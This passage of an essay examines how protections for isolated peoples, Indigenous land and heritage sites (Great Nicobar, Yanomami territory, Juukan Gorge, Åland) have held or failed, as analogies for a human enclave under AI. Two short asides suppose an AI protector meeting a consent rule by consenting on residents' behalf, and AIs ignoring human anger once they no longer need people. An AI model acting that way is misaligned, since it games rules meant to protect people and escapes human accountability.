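The protection has lasted mainly because hardly anyone would gain much by breaking it. North Sentinel is small and has no harbour, and the islanders may kill anyone who lands. They help enforce the protection this way, although arrows would do little against a government that wanted the land. Successive Indian governments have kept the policy and haven't tried to punish the islanders for the killings. But the sea around the island does have some value. In *A State-Backed Tribal Body—Without Authority—Grants Consent* (Pardikar 2026), Manish Chandi,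 a former adviser to the islands' tribal research institute, alleges that fish, lobsters and crabs from nearby reefs end up on the export market.

Even rare intrusions are dangerous, because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases. The incidents of 2006, 2018 and 2025 make three in 20 years, a rate of 15 a century. If each had a 5% chance of starting a fatal epidemic (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. A few trespassers could destroy the community even if the government's policy stayed the same.

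### A port on Great Nicobar

Great Nicobar is about 15 times as large as North Sentinel and lies less than 200 km from Sumatra. The Shompen live in its forests, mostly isolated from outsiders, and the Nicobarese live on the coast. The government plans to build a container port, a military and civilian airport, a power plant and a township, at a cost of ₹810 billion (roughly $9 billion), according to Mongabay India's *Tribal council calls recognition of forest rights on Great Nicobar Island false* (2026).

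The government also wants the project for military reasons. Press Information Bureau's *Great Nicobar Project* (2026), an official set of questions and answers, presents it as a way to monitor shipping and counter foreign powers in the Indian Ocean. It gives these figures for the land:

| Land on Great Nicobar | Square kilometres |
|---|---|
| Tribal reserve before the changes | 751.07 |
| Area planned for the project | 166.10 |
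| Overlap between the two | 84.10 |
| Part of the overlap in other use since 1972 | 11.03 |
| Reserve land the government is releasing | 73.07 |
| Land it is adding to the reserve | 76.98 |

The government is releasing nearly 10% of the reserve, although the reserve's official area will grow by 3.9 square kilometres. The added land doesn't make up for the loss, because the two peoples use particular places. The 2004 tsunami washed away 27 villages on the west and south coasts, and the government resettled those who survived in the east. The survivors have wanted to go home ever since, but the project would take over much of the southern coast.

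India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 gives village assemblies a formal role in settling forest peoples' claims and deciding whether to release their land. On Great Nicobar, the process took just over three weeks. The lieutenant governor set up a committee on 26 July 2022 to check claims. A special assembly approved the release of 166 square kilometres on 12 August, and the committee decided the next day that the release infringed nobody's rights. On 18 August the district's deputy commissioner certified that officials had settled all forest rights.

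Pardikar reports that the Nicobarese withdrew their agreement three months later, saying officials had rushed them into signing on the day they first heard of it. Meena Gupta, formerly the top civil servant in the tribal affairs ministry, has challenged the process in the Calcutta High Court. She argues that settlers from outside the tribes dominated the assembly and that officials have not processed any forest rights claims on the island.

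A state welfare body called AAJVS issued a no-objection certificate on behalf of the Shompen, who didn't sign anything themselves. AAJVS employs no Shompen, and the islands' two most senior officials run it. One of its founding members, the anthropologist Triloknath Pandit, told Pardikar that AAJVS had no right to issue the certificate. Chandi belonged to a government committee that managed to speak with some Shompen through a Nicobarese interpreter. Those Shompen said on camera that they didn't want anyone coming into their forests.

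An enclave after AI could have the same problem if its protector also chose who spoke for the residents. If a rule required the residents' consent to the loss of their land, an AI system responsible for their welfare could comply by consenting on their behalf.

The government says it followed every legal procedure, consulted anthropologists and will not displace either people. But in January 2026, tribal council members said officials had asked them to sign a "surrender certificate" for their ancestral villages, The Wire reported. In a letter to the tribal affairs minister on 30 June, the chiefs called the 2022 certificate false and demanded its withdrawal. They added that officials wouldn't let them clear a few trees for a children's playground because they stood on forest land.

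India's environmental court rejected a challenge to the Great Nicobar project in February 2026. On 5 October the Supreme Court left the remaining cases to the Calcutta High Court, which had set a final hearing for 25 and 26 November (Roy, *Supreme Court says Calcutta High Court can decide petitions*). One judge remarked that the constitution protects the preservation of culture as a fundamental right (Jain, 2026, *Great Nicobar Project*).

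At the October hearing, the attorney general argued that Gupta's petition should not continue now that tribal people had joined the litigation. Later that month, the government told the High Court that Nicobarese leaders were "not necessary or proper parties", according to Hindustan Times' *Nicobarese tribal leaders ‘not necessary or proper parties’* (2026). If the court accepted both arguments, very few people could bring the case. The Shompen can't realistically sue for themselves, so they may get a hearing only if outsiders are allowed to sue for them.

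### How Brazil recognises Indigenous land

Brazil's constitution of 1988 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to the land they traditionally occupy. In principle the right already exists, and the government only has to identify where it applies. The procedure has six steps:

1. Funai, the federal Indigenous agency, sends a team led by an anthropologist to study the land and propose a boundary.
2. Landowners, local governments and others can object until 90 days after Funai publishes the proposal.
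3. The justice minister accepts the boundary, asks for more work or rejects it.
4. Funai marks the boundary on the ground, and the government resettles other occupants and compensates them for buildings and improvements they made in good faith.
5. The president confirms the territory by decree.
6. Officials enter it in the land registry.

This can take decades. If Funai finds signs of an isolated group, it can ban outsiders from the area in the meantime, but it has to keep renewing the ban.

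A confirmed territory still belongs to the federal government, much as the United States holds land in trust for tribes. The residents have permanent and exclusive use of it, and nobody can buy it or gain rights to it by settling there. A rancher who clears forest before the president's decree may hope that the minister will move the boundary, but after the decree he has little hope of that, and the police have a much clearer reason to remove him.

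Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi tested the effect of this change in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020). Because Indigenous territories, like many parks, are often remote, Baragwanath and Bayi used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare forest just inside each border with forest just outside it, where conditions should otherwise be similar. They were looking for a sudden change at the border,

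τ = E[D | just inside] − E[D | just outside],

where D is the rate of deforestation and E means the average. They estimated this before and after territories received full title. With full title, deforestation was about two-thirds lower just inside the border. Without it, they found no significant difference.

That is strong evidence that the final steps matter, at least near borders, where most invaders arrive. The result assumes that the timing of presidential decrees had little to do with local threats to the forest. If presidents tended to confirm territories where ranchers had already lost interest, the study would overstate the effect of title. Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest*, also found a benefit in the Atlantic Forest, a very different region that people have largely cleared.

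Federal ownership may not be the best form of title, though. *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* found that public reserves in Amazonia, including Indigenous territories, reduced deforestation less than land owned in common by quilombolas did. Quilombolas are communities descended largely from people who escaped slavery. The difference held after the researchers accounted for how much forest each area had at the start, but other differences between the places could still explain it.

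### Gold in Yanomami territory

Governments have seldom cut back Brazil's protected areas by law, as the figures for Amazonia showed. The Yanomami, in the far north of the country, suffered mainly because the government failed to enforce a law that remained in place.

Tens of thousands of gold miners invaded Yanomami land in Brazil in the 1980s and brought malaria and violence. In 1992 the president confirmed a Yanomami territory of about 96,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Portugal, and the government removed most of the miners. Many later returned as the price of gold rose and enforcement weakened, especially under Jair Bolsonaro, who was president from 2019 to 2022 and wanted to open Indigenous land to mining.

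According to Hutukara, a Yanomami association, mining had damaged about 5,000 hectares of the territory by the end of 2022, four times as much as in October 2018. An estimated 20,000 miners were working there. They polluted rivers with mercury, drove away game and helped to spread malaria, and health workers abandoned some clinics because of the violence. Many children died of hunger and treatable diseases. A study of forest cover would have shown the protection to be almost intact, because the damaged area was only 0.05% of the territory.

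In January 2023, weeks after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president, the government declared a public health emergency. The next month it began expelling the miners by restricting flights, blocking supplies on the rivers, and destroying aircraft and equipment. Most left, but some came back later that year when the armed forces reduced their support. The government set up a permanent office in the region in 2024 to coordinate the work, and by early 2025 it reported that active mining had fallen by more than 90% in a year.

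People's health recovered more slowly. Recorded deaths rose in 2023, partly because returning health workers found previously uncounted deaths, then fell in the first half of 2024.

The Yanomami had full title to their land throughout. The title didn't keep the miners out, but it let a government willing to act remove them without first settling who owned the land. An enclave would need both a clear title and a protector that keeps paying for guards.

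### The dispute over 1988

Land that does not yet have full title faces a different threat. Brazilian farm groups and their allies in Congress argue that Indigenous peoples can claim only land they occupied, or were already fighting for in court, on 5 October 1988, the day the constitution took effect. This cut-off is called the *marco temporal* (time limit).

Supporters of the 1988 cutoff say it would protect farmers who bought their land legally and have worked it for generations. But many Indigenous groups were absent from their land in 1988 because settlers or the government had driven them out, so the rule would reward evictions that happened before then. It would be particularly unfair to isolated peoples, who may leave few traces and could hardly have gone to court.

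The Supreme Court rejected the cut-off in September 2023. Congress wrote it into law within months, overriding Lula's veto. In December 2025 the Court struck it down again, as Crítica's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026) explains. That month the Senate also approved an amendment to put the cut-off in the constitution, but the amendment would also need the votes of three-fifths of the lower house.

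Indigenous organisations think the Court left other harmful parts of the law standing. According to Agência Brasil's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026), they object to weaker rules on consulting Indigenous peoples and to the criteria for compensating invaders who built on the land in "good faith". Higher compensation increases what the government has to spend before a community can get its land back.

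The Court began considering appeals on 7 August 2026 but paused a week later when a judge asked for more time, according to *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal* (Brasil de Fato, 2026). Meanwhile, the lower house has advanced a bill that would dismantle the administrative procedure for recognising land, according to *Câmara faz ofensiva contra direitos indígenas em meio a julgamento decisivo* (Levi, 2026). That article carries a text by Cimi, a Catholic organisation that campaigns for Indigenous rights.

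On 13 August, Brazil's Supreme Court confirmed that Congress has 24 months to regulate how Indigenous peoples take part in legal mining on their land (Brasil de Fato, *STF manda Congresso regulamentar mineração em terra indígena em até dois anos*, 2026). A good law could give communities more control and a share of the profits. But isolated groups can't negotiate a share, and a legal mine could be as deadly to them as an illegal one.

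### How many groups remain

Survival International, a London-based Indigenous rights group, counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries in October 2025. Of these, 124 are in Brazil, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). Survival estimates that logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining about 40% and agribusiness about 20%, according to CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*.

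People who hide are hard to count, and Survival used years of field research, interviews and expeditions to do it, according to Popular Science's *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036*. Funai lists 114 reports of isolated groups in Brazil but has confirmed fewer than 30. An unconfirmed group may well exist, and the government has an incentive not to look, since confirmation would oblige it to protect more land.

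Survival also warns that half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years if governments and companies don't act. Field research can document threats, but it can't easily show how quickly they will kill people, and Survival, as a campaign group, has a reason to emphasise the worst case. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse the forecast, though he agreed that the world was at a tipping point.

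### Does isolation resemble a zoo?

A policy of no contact also keeps out medicine, schooling and news of the world, and it is outsiders who make that choice. Critics say this treats isolated peoples like animals in a zoo. The comparison has sometimes been uncomfortably close. Tourists drive through the Jarawa's reserve on a public road hoping to see them, and in 2012 a video of Jarawa women dancing for food caused a scandal.

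The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill made a more practical objection in Science in 2015. They argued that small isolated populations probably can't survive in the long run, and that many avoid outsiders out of fear and might welcome contact if they knew it was safe. They wanted governments to organise careful contact, with doctors present, before loggers or miners made contact by accident.

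Survival replies that these peoples refuse contact deliberately, and their behaviour often supports this. The Sentinelese have driven visitors away for generations. In Brazil, after attackers had killed the rest of his people, a man whom journalists called the Man of the Hole lived alone for about 26 years until his death in 2022. Funai officers left him tools and seeds, but when they came too close he wounded one with an arrow.

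Shooting at an approaching boat is good evidence that people don't want strangers on their land. It is weaker evidence that they would refuse medicine, because they may never have heard of antibiotics. Children are also born into isolation without having chosen it. But first contact has often killed a large part of a community through disease. Contact is also very hard to reverse, so forcing it on people may take away their choice to be left alone, while waiting leaves them free to choose contact later.

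Isolation is much less like a zoo if the rules restrict only outsiders. The Shompen of Great Nicobar sometimes come out of the forest to collect government rations, although they seldom let outsiders visit their homes. In 2014, members of an isolated group in western Brazil approached a village after violent attacks on their people, and a government medical team treated them for flu. A protector has to keep doctors and interpreters ready, even if years pass between contacts. The only interpreter for meetings with the Shompen has worked for the state welfare body for more than 15 years, and it still pays him by the day.

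## World Heritage sites and Juukan Gorge: protecting places for their past or rarity

Governments also protect places where nobody lives. They keep developers away from ruins, old docks, rock shelters and the last herds of rare animals because these things are beautiful or irreplaceable. Some people hope AIs would spare humanity for much the same reason, as the species that made them. The record of heritage sites shows how well that kind of regard protects them when somebody wants to build a bridge or mine iron ore.

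### What a World Heritage listing does

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, keeps the World Heritage List under a 1972 treaty. A government nominates a place in its own territory, experts assess it, and a committee of 21 member states decides whether to list it. By late July 2026, the list had 1,273 sites and 196 countries had joined the treaty, according to Xinhua's *25 new properties added to UNESCO World Heritage List* (2026).

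Each site stays under the sovereignty of the country it is in. The committee can ask for reports, send inspectors and put a site on the List of World Heritage in Danger. As a last resort it can remove a site from the World Heritage List, but after that it has nothing left to threaten. It can't fine a government or order builders to stop. The state is therefore still the protector, and the committee is a weak outside guarantor, meaning a party other than the protector that has promised to uphold a protection and can impose a penalty if it is broken. Here the penalty is embarrassment and perhaps some lost tourism.

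A listing is much stronger if national law backs it. In the early 1980s the Australian state of Tasmania was preparing to dam a river in a wilderness that had just joined the World Heritage list. The federal parliament banned the dam, and in 1983 Australia's High Court upheld the ban by four votes to three, because the constitution lets the federal government carry out treaties such as the World Heritage Convention. This protection still depended on a federal government that was willing to use its power.

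### Oman, Dresden and Liverpool

The committee has fully deleted three sites. The first was Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary, in 2007. Hunters had killed the last wild Arabian oryx in 1972, and Oman brought the species back a decade later by releasing captive-bred animals. The sanctuary had 450 oryx in 1996 but only 65 by the time of the deletion, with about four breeding pairs, according to UN News' *Oman sanctuary first site to be removed from UNESCO’s World Heritage List*. The committee deleted the site after Oman cut its area by 90%, as described earlier, removing land covered by oil concessions, but the deletion did not help the remaining oryx.

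Dresden's stretch of the Elbe valley lost its World Heritage status over a road bridge. The valley joined the list in 2004, and in 2005 about two-thirds of voters in a local referendum supported a four-lane bridge across it. The committee put the valley on the danger list in 2006, and opponents of the bridge proposed a tunnel instead. German courts held that the city had to respect the referendum result. In 2009 the committee removed the valley from the list by 14 votes to 5, with two abstentions, according to the enthusiasts' website World Heritage Site. UN News' *Dresden dropped from UN World Heritage List owing to new bridge* reports that Germany could nominate a Dresden site again. The bridge opened in 2013.

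Liverpool's waterfront joined the World Heritage List in 2004 as a record of a great trading port. The committee put it on the danger list in 2012 because of a plan to redevelop the northern docks, and deleted it in July 2021 by 13 votes to 5. By then the city had also approved a football stadium on a dock closed since 1988. UNESCO thought the stadium would seriously damage the site. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the mayor, Joanne Anderson, replied that she couldn't understand why UNESCO would prefer the dock to "remain a derelict wasteland". Everton Football Club moved into the stadium in 2025.

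Anderson had a point, because a poor city had to give up jobs and investment to preserve a view that mattered more to people elsewhere. In both cities, outsiders wanted to preserve something that many residents wanted to change. An enclave that survived because outsiders admired its way of life could face the same dispute. If its residents wanted better houses or new technology, the protector might object that they were destroying what it had promised to protect.

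No site has been fully deleted from the list since Liverpool. *World Heritage Site* still listed only three full deletions in January 2026. The list had 1,248 sites when the committee met that July, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO World Heritage Committee opens annual session in S. Korea's Busan* (2026), and the 25 sites it added account for the whole increase in the total. In 2017 the committee dropped Georgia's Bagrati Cathedral after a heavy-handed reconstruction, but it kept the monastery that shared the listing.

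### Why three deletions understate the damage

Only three of the 1,276 sites ever listed have been deleted, but this rate of 0.24% is a poor measure of how safe World Heritage sites are. A site is deleted only when the committee decides to give up on it, which it very rarely does. Most of the committee's members are states with sites of their own, so they have reason to be lenient.

Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve was the only site besides Liverpool that advisers recommended removing from the World Heritage List in 2021, according to The EastAfrican's *Liverpool joins Oryx Sanctuary, Elbe Valley on names dropped* (2021). Poachers had killed most of its elephants, and Tanzania was building a huge hydroelectric dam inside it. The committee still kept it on the list.

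The danger list gives a better idea of how many sites are in trouble. It had 52 sites in 2021, about 4.5% of the total, and the committee added six more in 2026. It is still an imperfect measure of broken promises, because some sites are on it due to war or earthquakes, and governments influence what gets listed. The United States asked for the Everglades to go back on the list in 2010 to draw attention to the wetland's problems, while Australia successfully lobbied to keep the Great Barrier Reef off it in 2021. The committee also planned to review the condition of 147 sites in 2026, almost 12% of all World Heritage sites. A review doesn't prove that a site has lost anything, but the gap between that 12% and the 0.24% deleted shows that deletions are a poor measure of erosion.

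### Oil in Virunga

World Heritage status has sometimes helped to stop a profitable project. Virunga, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, is Africa's oldest national park and home to about a third of the world's mountain gorillas. UNESCO made it a World Heritage site in 1979 and added it to the list of sites in danger in 1994. The Congolese government still gave oil companies rights to explore in areas that overlapped the park.

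One of them, the London-listed company SOCO International, began preparing to explore. The conservation group WWF filed a complaint under international guidelines for business conduct, UNESCO and the British government objected, and a documentary brought the dispute to a much wider audience. In June 2014 SOCO agreed to finish its seismic survey and then leave. It promised not to drill unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that drilling was compatible with the park's World Heritage status. The French company Total had already promised to stay out of the park.

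The campaign worked because SOCO had shareholders and a reputation in London. It put much less pressure on the Congolese government, which was responsible for protecting the park. The government put oil blocks overlapping the park up for auction in 2022, then cancelled the auction in October 2024 after receiving few acceptable bids. As in Alaska's Arctic refuge, the oil is still there, and a later bidder may care less about British opinion.

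They also had no comparable way to put pressure on the armed groups in the park. Threats to a company's reputation can stop it from drilling for oil, but they do little to stop armed groups, which don't answer to shareholders. The M23 rebel movement returned to war in late 2021 and took control of large parts of Virunga, where people cut down trees to make charcoal.

### The law that allowed the blast at Juukan Gorge

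Juukan Gorge, which was never a World Heritage site, is in the Pilbara, a dry region of Western Australia that produces much of the world's iron ore. It is on the traditional land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura peoples (PKKP). On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto legally set off explosives there to extend its Brockman 4 mine, wrecking two rock shelters with evidence of human use going back some 46,000 years.

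Western Australia's Aboriginal Heritage Act of 1972 made it a crime to damage an Aboriginal site without consent. At first, the trustees of the state museum decided whether to consent. When they refused to let an oil company drill at a site on Noonkanbah Station, the government directed them to agree, and in 1980 it changed the law so that a minister would decide, taking into account the "general interest of the community". Landowners, including mining companies, could appeal against the minister's decision, but Aboriginal people couldn't. In 1992 the state parliament exempted about 193 square kilometres around the Marandoo iron ore mine from the law. This history comes from the federal parliamentary committee that later investigated the Juukan Gorge blast (Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, 2021).

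The heritage protection law became the normal way to get permission to destroy heritage, and refusals became rare. Up to 2004, the state's heritage advisers approved 702 of 957 applications, refused 32 and sent the rest back to the applicants. From 2008 to 2011, ministers approved 302 of 360, including 12 that the advisers had opposed. AUSPUBLAW's *Sorry, not sorry* (2020) explains that a court described the consent as a right to do "what would otherwise be a criminal act".

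### A consent that nobody could reopen

Archaeologists first dug at the larger shelter, Juukan 2, in 2008. They estimated that people had used it for about 21,000 years and recommended that Rio Tinto protect it. In 2011 the PKKP signed an agreement that gave them a share of mining income. It also stopped them from objecting to the company's projects, or from asking the government to protect a site unless the company agreed. A PKKP director told the inquiry that many members wouldn't have read the 740-page agreement.

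Rio Tinto considered four designs for extending the mine. Three would have spared the shelters, but the company never showed the PKKP these options, according to SBS. In October 2013 it applied for consent to destroy the shelters. On the form, it entered "N/A" for the sites' significance to living Aboriginal people, although two reports it had paid for said otherwise, and it left out the archaeologists' recommendation. It also sent the draft notice to an organisation that no longer handled such notices for the PKKP. State officials didn't compare the form with the reports. The minister consented in December.

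The most important discoveries came a few months later, in 2014, when archaeologists returned to rescue what they could before mining began. They recovered more than 7,000 objects, more than doubled the estimated age of the site, and found genetic evidence linking it to today's PKKP. The findings could not change the decision. Ben Wyatt, the minister in 2020, told the inquiry that once the government had given consent, "there is effectively nothing I can do".

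According to *Critical reflections on the Juukan Gorge parliamentary inquiry* (2023), once Rio Tinto had the consent, it removed details about the shelters from its mine planning system because their significance no longer affected its plans. The people who planned the blast therefore got no warning, even though some of the objects were on display in the mine's office.

In the first section's model, V, the value of leaving the site alone, had risen sharply, but the minister had compared it with O, the opportunity cost, only once. An expiry date on the consent could have helped. Nearly six and a half years passed between the consent and the blast, so a five-year permit would have run out in December 2018 and required a new decision, which the 2014 finds could have informed. An enclave could have the same problem if its founders agreed in advance to let the protector use some of the land later,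 before they knew how much that land would matter.

### The last ten days

The PKKP and Rio Tinto disagree about what the PKKP knew. The company says it had discussed the effects on the shelters with them for years. The PKKP say that mine plans showed the shelters outside the pit, and that a mine manager told their heritage adviser in October 2019 that the shelters were safe. The company denies that the manager said this.

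On 15 May 2020, after asking to visit the gorge, the PKKP learned the blast was days away. Rio Tinto told them it had already loaded all the holes with explosives. In fact it had loaded 226 of 382, and it kept loading until 19 May. The company later said the explosives in the first 226 holes did most of the damage, so stopping then would not have saved the shelters.

The PKKP's lawyer contacted the federal government about an emergency order under a 1984 heritage law. He first called the wrong minister's office, and the right one didn't call him back. Rio Tinto's lawyers then pointed out that, under their agreement, the PKKP had to give 30 working days' notice and get the company's permission before applying. By then, explosives experts had advised that the charges would be dangerous to remove and couldn't stay in the ground for long.

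Rio Tinto did remove seven explosive charges that threatened three other heritage sites. Its consent didn't cover those sites, so damaging them would have been a crime. This is fairly good evidence that the legal penalty affected what the company did, and that the two shelters were exposed because no such penalty applied to them.

### What the company gained and lost

The blast gave access to more than eight million tonnes of high-grade ore worth about US$96 million, or A$132 million, according to The Assay. SBS's *'Inexcusable'* values it at $188 million. The difference may come from confusing Australian and American dollars, since *Critical reflections* gives $135 million, and US$135 million was then worth about A$188 million. The lowest estimate works out at about US$12 a tonne, when iron ore was selling for around US$100, so it can't be the sale price and is probably the profit.

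On that estimate, the ore was worth about 1% of Rio Tinto's 2020 profit, so the company could easily have afforded to leave it in the ground. But a mine planner compares the value of one pit design with that of another, not with the whole company's profit.

If the blast had been illegal, the largest fine for a first offence would have been A$50,000, or 0.04% of the ore's estimated value. Public anger had much more effect. Rio Tinto first cut some executives' bonuses. After investors protested that this was too lenient, the company announced in September 2020 that its chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, and two other senior executives would leave. Jacques's total pay for the year still rose to about £7 million, mainly because of share awards from earlier years.

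The parliamentary inquiry published an interim report in December 2020 and a final one in October 2021. It called for a national heritage law that would let traditional owners refuse consent, but it had no power to make anyone adopt one. The final report found that Juukan 2 was probably damaged beyond repair, although Juukan 1 was largely intact.

The scandal helped protect other places. Rio Tinto had permission to destroy about 1,700 more sites, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Senate report scathing of Juukan Gorge destruction* (2020). The company agreed not to use its consent to destroy one 40,000-year-old shelter at its Silvergrass mine, stopped mining around Juukan Gorge, and began renegotiating its agreements with traditional owners. BHP, another large mining company, released Aboriginal groups from clauses that kept them from speaking out.

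However, concern for its reputation deters a company from destroying sites only if somebody is likely to notice. The Wintawari Guruma Aboriginal Corporation, which represents neighbours of the PKKP, told the inquiry that mining had destroyed at least 434 heritage sites on its people's land, and hardly any of them made international news. Suppose that one destroyed site in 400 causes a scandal and that the company gains US$96 million from destroying each site. Sparing all 400 would make financial sense only if the scandal cost the company more than about US$38 billion. This example exaggerates the problem, because most sites have less ore under them and a careful company could have guessed that destroying a 46,000-year-old shelter would cause more anger than most. But it shows why occasional outrage did little to stop companies from routinely destroying sites.

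Concern for reputation also restrains only those who need other people's goodwill. Rio Tinto needed investors, government permits and the cooperation of Aboriginal groups across the Pilbara. Another mining company, Fortescue, applied for leases over part of the area where Rio Tinto had agreed to stop, and declined to rule out mining there. AIs that no longer needed human customers, workers or voters would have even less reason to worry about human anger, though they might still care what other AIs thought of them.

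### A stronger law that lasted a few months

Western Australia replaced the 1972 law with the Aboriginal Cultural Heritage Act 2021. Mining companies and other developers would have to negotiate a plan with local Aboriginal organisations before doing anything likely to cause serious harm to a site, and companies that broke the law could be fined up to A$10 million. Aboriginal groups had criticised the draft because the minister would still make the decision when the two sides couldn't agree.

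The main provisions took effect on 1 July 2023. They applied to farmers and other landowners as well as miners, and many people with more than 1,100 square metres of land had to work out whether they needed a permit to dig a hole or put up a fence. Farm groups said the rules were confusing and expensive, and nearly 30,000 people signed a petition to delay them. On 8 August, the state's premier announced the law's repeal. The old law returned in November with amendments.

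The law failed because it also placed small burdens on thousands of people who had never threatened a rock shelter. The large mining companies whose conduct had prompted the law did not bring it down, since they already employed heritage specialists and could handle the paperwork. A narrower law aimed at mines and major construction would have left some sites exposed, but far fewer people would have opposed it.

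The amended 1972 law, still in force in 2026, corrects the most obvious fault. Winyama's *A Way Forward After Juukan Gorge* explains that anyone with consent to damage a site must now tell the minister about important new information. The minister can then change or cancel the consent. Native title holders, whose traditional rights to the land a court has recognised, can also ask a tribunal to review a decision, but the premier can take over cases of state or regional importance.

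Ministers have used the power to revise old permits. In September 2024, the minister amended a 2008 consent held by Hamersley Iron, a Rio Tinto subsidiary, according to a list from the Government of Western Australia (2025). The list gives only dates and places, so it doesn't establish whether any amendment saved a site.

According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Commonwealth cultural heritage protection applications are on the rise*, the national law that the inquiry recommended hasn't replaced the 1984 law, and applications under the 1984 law are increasing. Rio Tinto has gone further than the state requires. In 2025 it signed an agreement that involves the PKKP in planning mines on their land from the start, and in September 2026 it reached an interim agreement with the Ngarlawangga people, who live further east (Arnoldi, 2026, *Rio Tinto signs new interim agreement with native group*). But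 under state law, the minister can still consent to the destruction of a site when its traditional owners object.

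## Åland and Antarctica: two protections that have lasted

The people of Åland, a Swedish-speaking archipelago that belongs to Finland, can veto changes to their autonomy, whereas traditional owners in Western Australia can only object to the destruction of a site. Åland has governed itself since 1922, and outsiders still can't freely buy land there. In Antarctica, a treaty has kept out military bases and new territorial claims since 1961, and nobody has ever run a commercial mine there.

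Åland and Antarctica matter because a record of failures alone would make every protection look doomed. But lasting a long time is good evidence of a protection's strength only if somebody had a reason to break it. Åland is small and Antarctica is remote and frozen, so perhaps few people wanted either enough to try.

### The settlement of 1921

Åland is a group of about 6,500 islands and skerries in the Baltic, between Sweden and mainland Finland, with about 30,000 people. Sweden lost it to Russia in 1809 along with the rest of Finland. Russia built a large fortress there, which British and French forces destroyed in 1854 during the Crimean War. In the peace settlement of 1856, Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify the islands again.

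When Finland became independent in 1917, most Ålanders wanted to rejoin Sweden. In an unofficial vote in 1919, more than 95% of voters supported this. Finland offered them self-government, which they at first refused. In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland on condition that it guaranteed their Swedish language, culture and local customs. According to Peifer's *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones* (2026), Sweden accepted the decision only reluctantly.

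That October, ten states signed a convention to keep soldiers off the islands: Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Poland and Sweden. Soviet Russia did not sign. The *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (HMSO, 1922) bans fortifications and military bases. In peacetime, Finland may send one or two light warships on visits, and its military aircraft may fly over the islands but land only in an emergency. In wartime the islands are neutral, though Finland may lay mines around them and fight off a sudden attack until the other signatories can help.

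The signatories were outside guarantors, and they had a plan in case one of them broke the agreement. They would ask the League's Council to decide what to do, and the accused state's vote wouldn't count. If the other Council members couldn't agree unanimously, each signatory could still carry out any measure that two-thirds of those members supported. The signatories also agreed that the convention would stay in force whatever else changed in the Baltic.

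### Two parliaments have to agree

Åland's present Autonomy Act took effect in 1993 and is the third since 1920. The *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (Finlex, 2021, English translation) lets Åland make its own laws in areas including schools, health care, housing, farming and the environment. Finland keeps foreign policy, defence and most criminal law. Finland's president can annul an Åland law only if it goes beyond Åland's powers or affects the country's security.

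Neither parliament can change the Act alone. Finland's parliament has to follow the procedure for amending the constitution, which normally means two votes with an election in between and a two-thirds majority in the second. Åland's parliament also has to approve the change by two-thirds of the votes cast. Åland has about 0.5% of Finland's population, but if all 30 members of its parliament vote, 11 of them can block a change that every member of Finland's 200-seat parliament supports.

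The Sioux and Kiowa treaties also required the consent of the people they protected, but the U.S. Congress could override the treaties with an ordinary law. Finland's parliament would have to break its own constitutional rules to override Åland's protections. That would worry many Finns with no particular interest in the islands, because they depend on the same rules.

The Act also requires Finland to get the consent of Åland's government before evacuating residents from Åland or allowing a nuclear power plant there. But if Finland needs land for its ordinary administration and Åland doesn't provide a suitable plot, Finland can acquire one without Åland's cooperation.

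### Why outsiders can't buy out the islanders

The community's main defence against outside buyers is the right of domicile, a kind of local citizenship. Children who live on Åland and are Finnish citizens have it if either parent does. Other Finnish citizens can apply after living there for five years if they speak adequate Swedish. Islanders lose the right if they live elsewhere for more than five years, according to Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile*.

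Only people with this right can vote for Åland's parliament or buy land without special restrictions. Åland can also stop others from running a business, unless they live there, work from home and employ only their spouse and young children. Its government can make exceptions to the rules on land and business. A wider group can vote in some municipal elections.

These rules reinforce one another. If a company moved 10,000 workers to Åland, they would be a large group relative to the electorate, but they couldn't vote for the parliament until they had lived there for five years, learned Swedish and become Finnish citizens, so they couldn't quickly elect politicians who would abolish the limits on buying land. Country Studies' *Finland* explains that the 1975 law containing those limits also has constitutional status.

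An Åland farmer who needs money can sell land to another islander, but an outsider generally needs the government's permission to buy. This rule protects the community's land less than inalienable title would, because individuals can still sell, but more than ordinary ownership does, because the community decides who may buy. American allotment had no lasting rule of this kind, so settlers could buy up the plots one at a time.

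Sellers pay for that protection. If an outsider would offer €300,000 for a stretch of shore and the best local offer is €200,000, the rule costs the owner €100,000. If a data centre company offered €10 million, many owners would want to abolish the rule. The right of domicile stops islanders from selling to outsiders individually, but they could still do so collectively if Åland's parliament and Finland's agreed to abolish it.

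The rule also has gaps. It is strictest for plots larger than 4,000 square metres, according to Åland Living's *Buy property*. Nordic Co-operation's *Housing in Åland* explains that any European Union (EU) citizen can buy a flat through shares in a housing company, because the law treats the shares as movable property, and that people elsewhere can inherit land under Finland's inheritance law. Anyone who can legally live in Finland can also rent a home on Åland.

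### How many people still speak Swedish

The share of Åland's residents with Swedish as their first language fell from about 95% in 1990 to about 90% in 2010 and 86% in the early 2020s. The number of Swedish speakers still rose, from about 23,000 to 26,000, because the population grew. The share of Finnish speakers stayed at around 5%. Most of the decline in the Swedish-speaking share came from the arrival of people who spoke other languages, such as Latvian and Romanian, and had moved to the islands for work.

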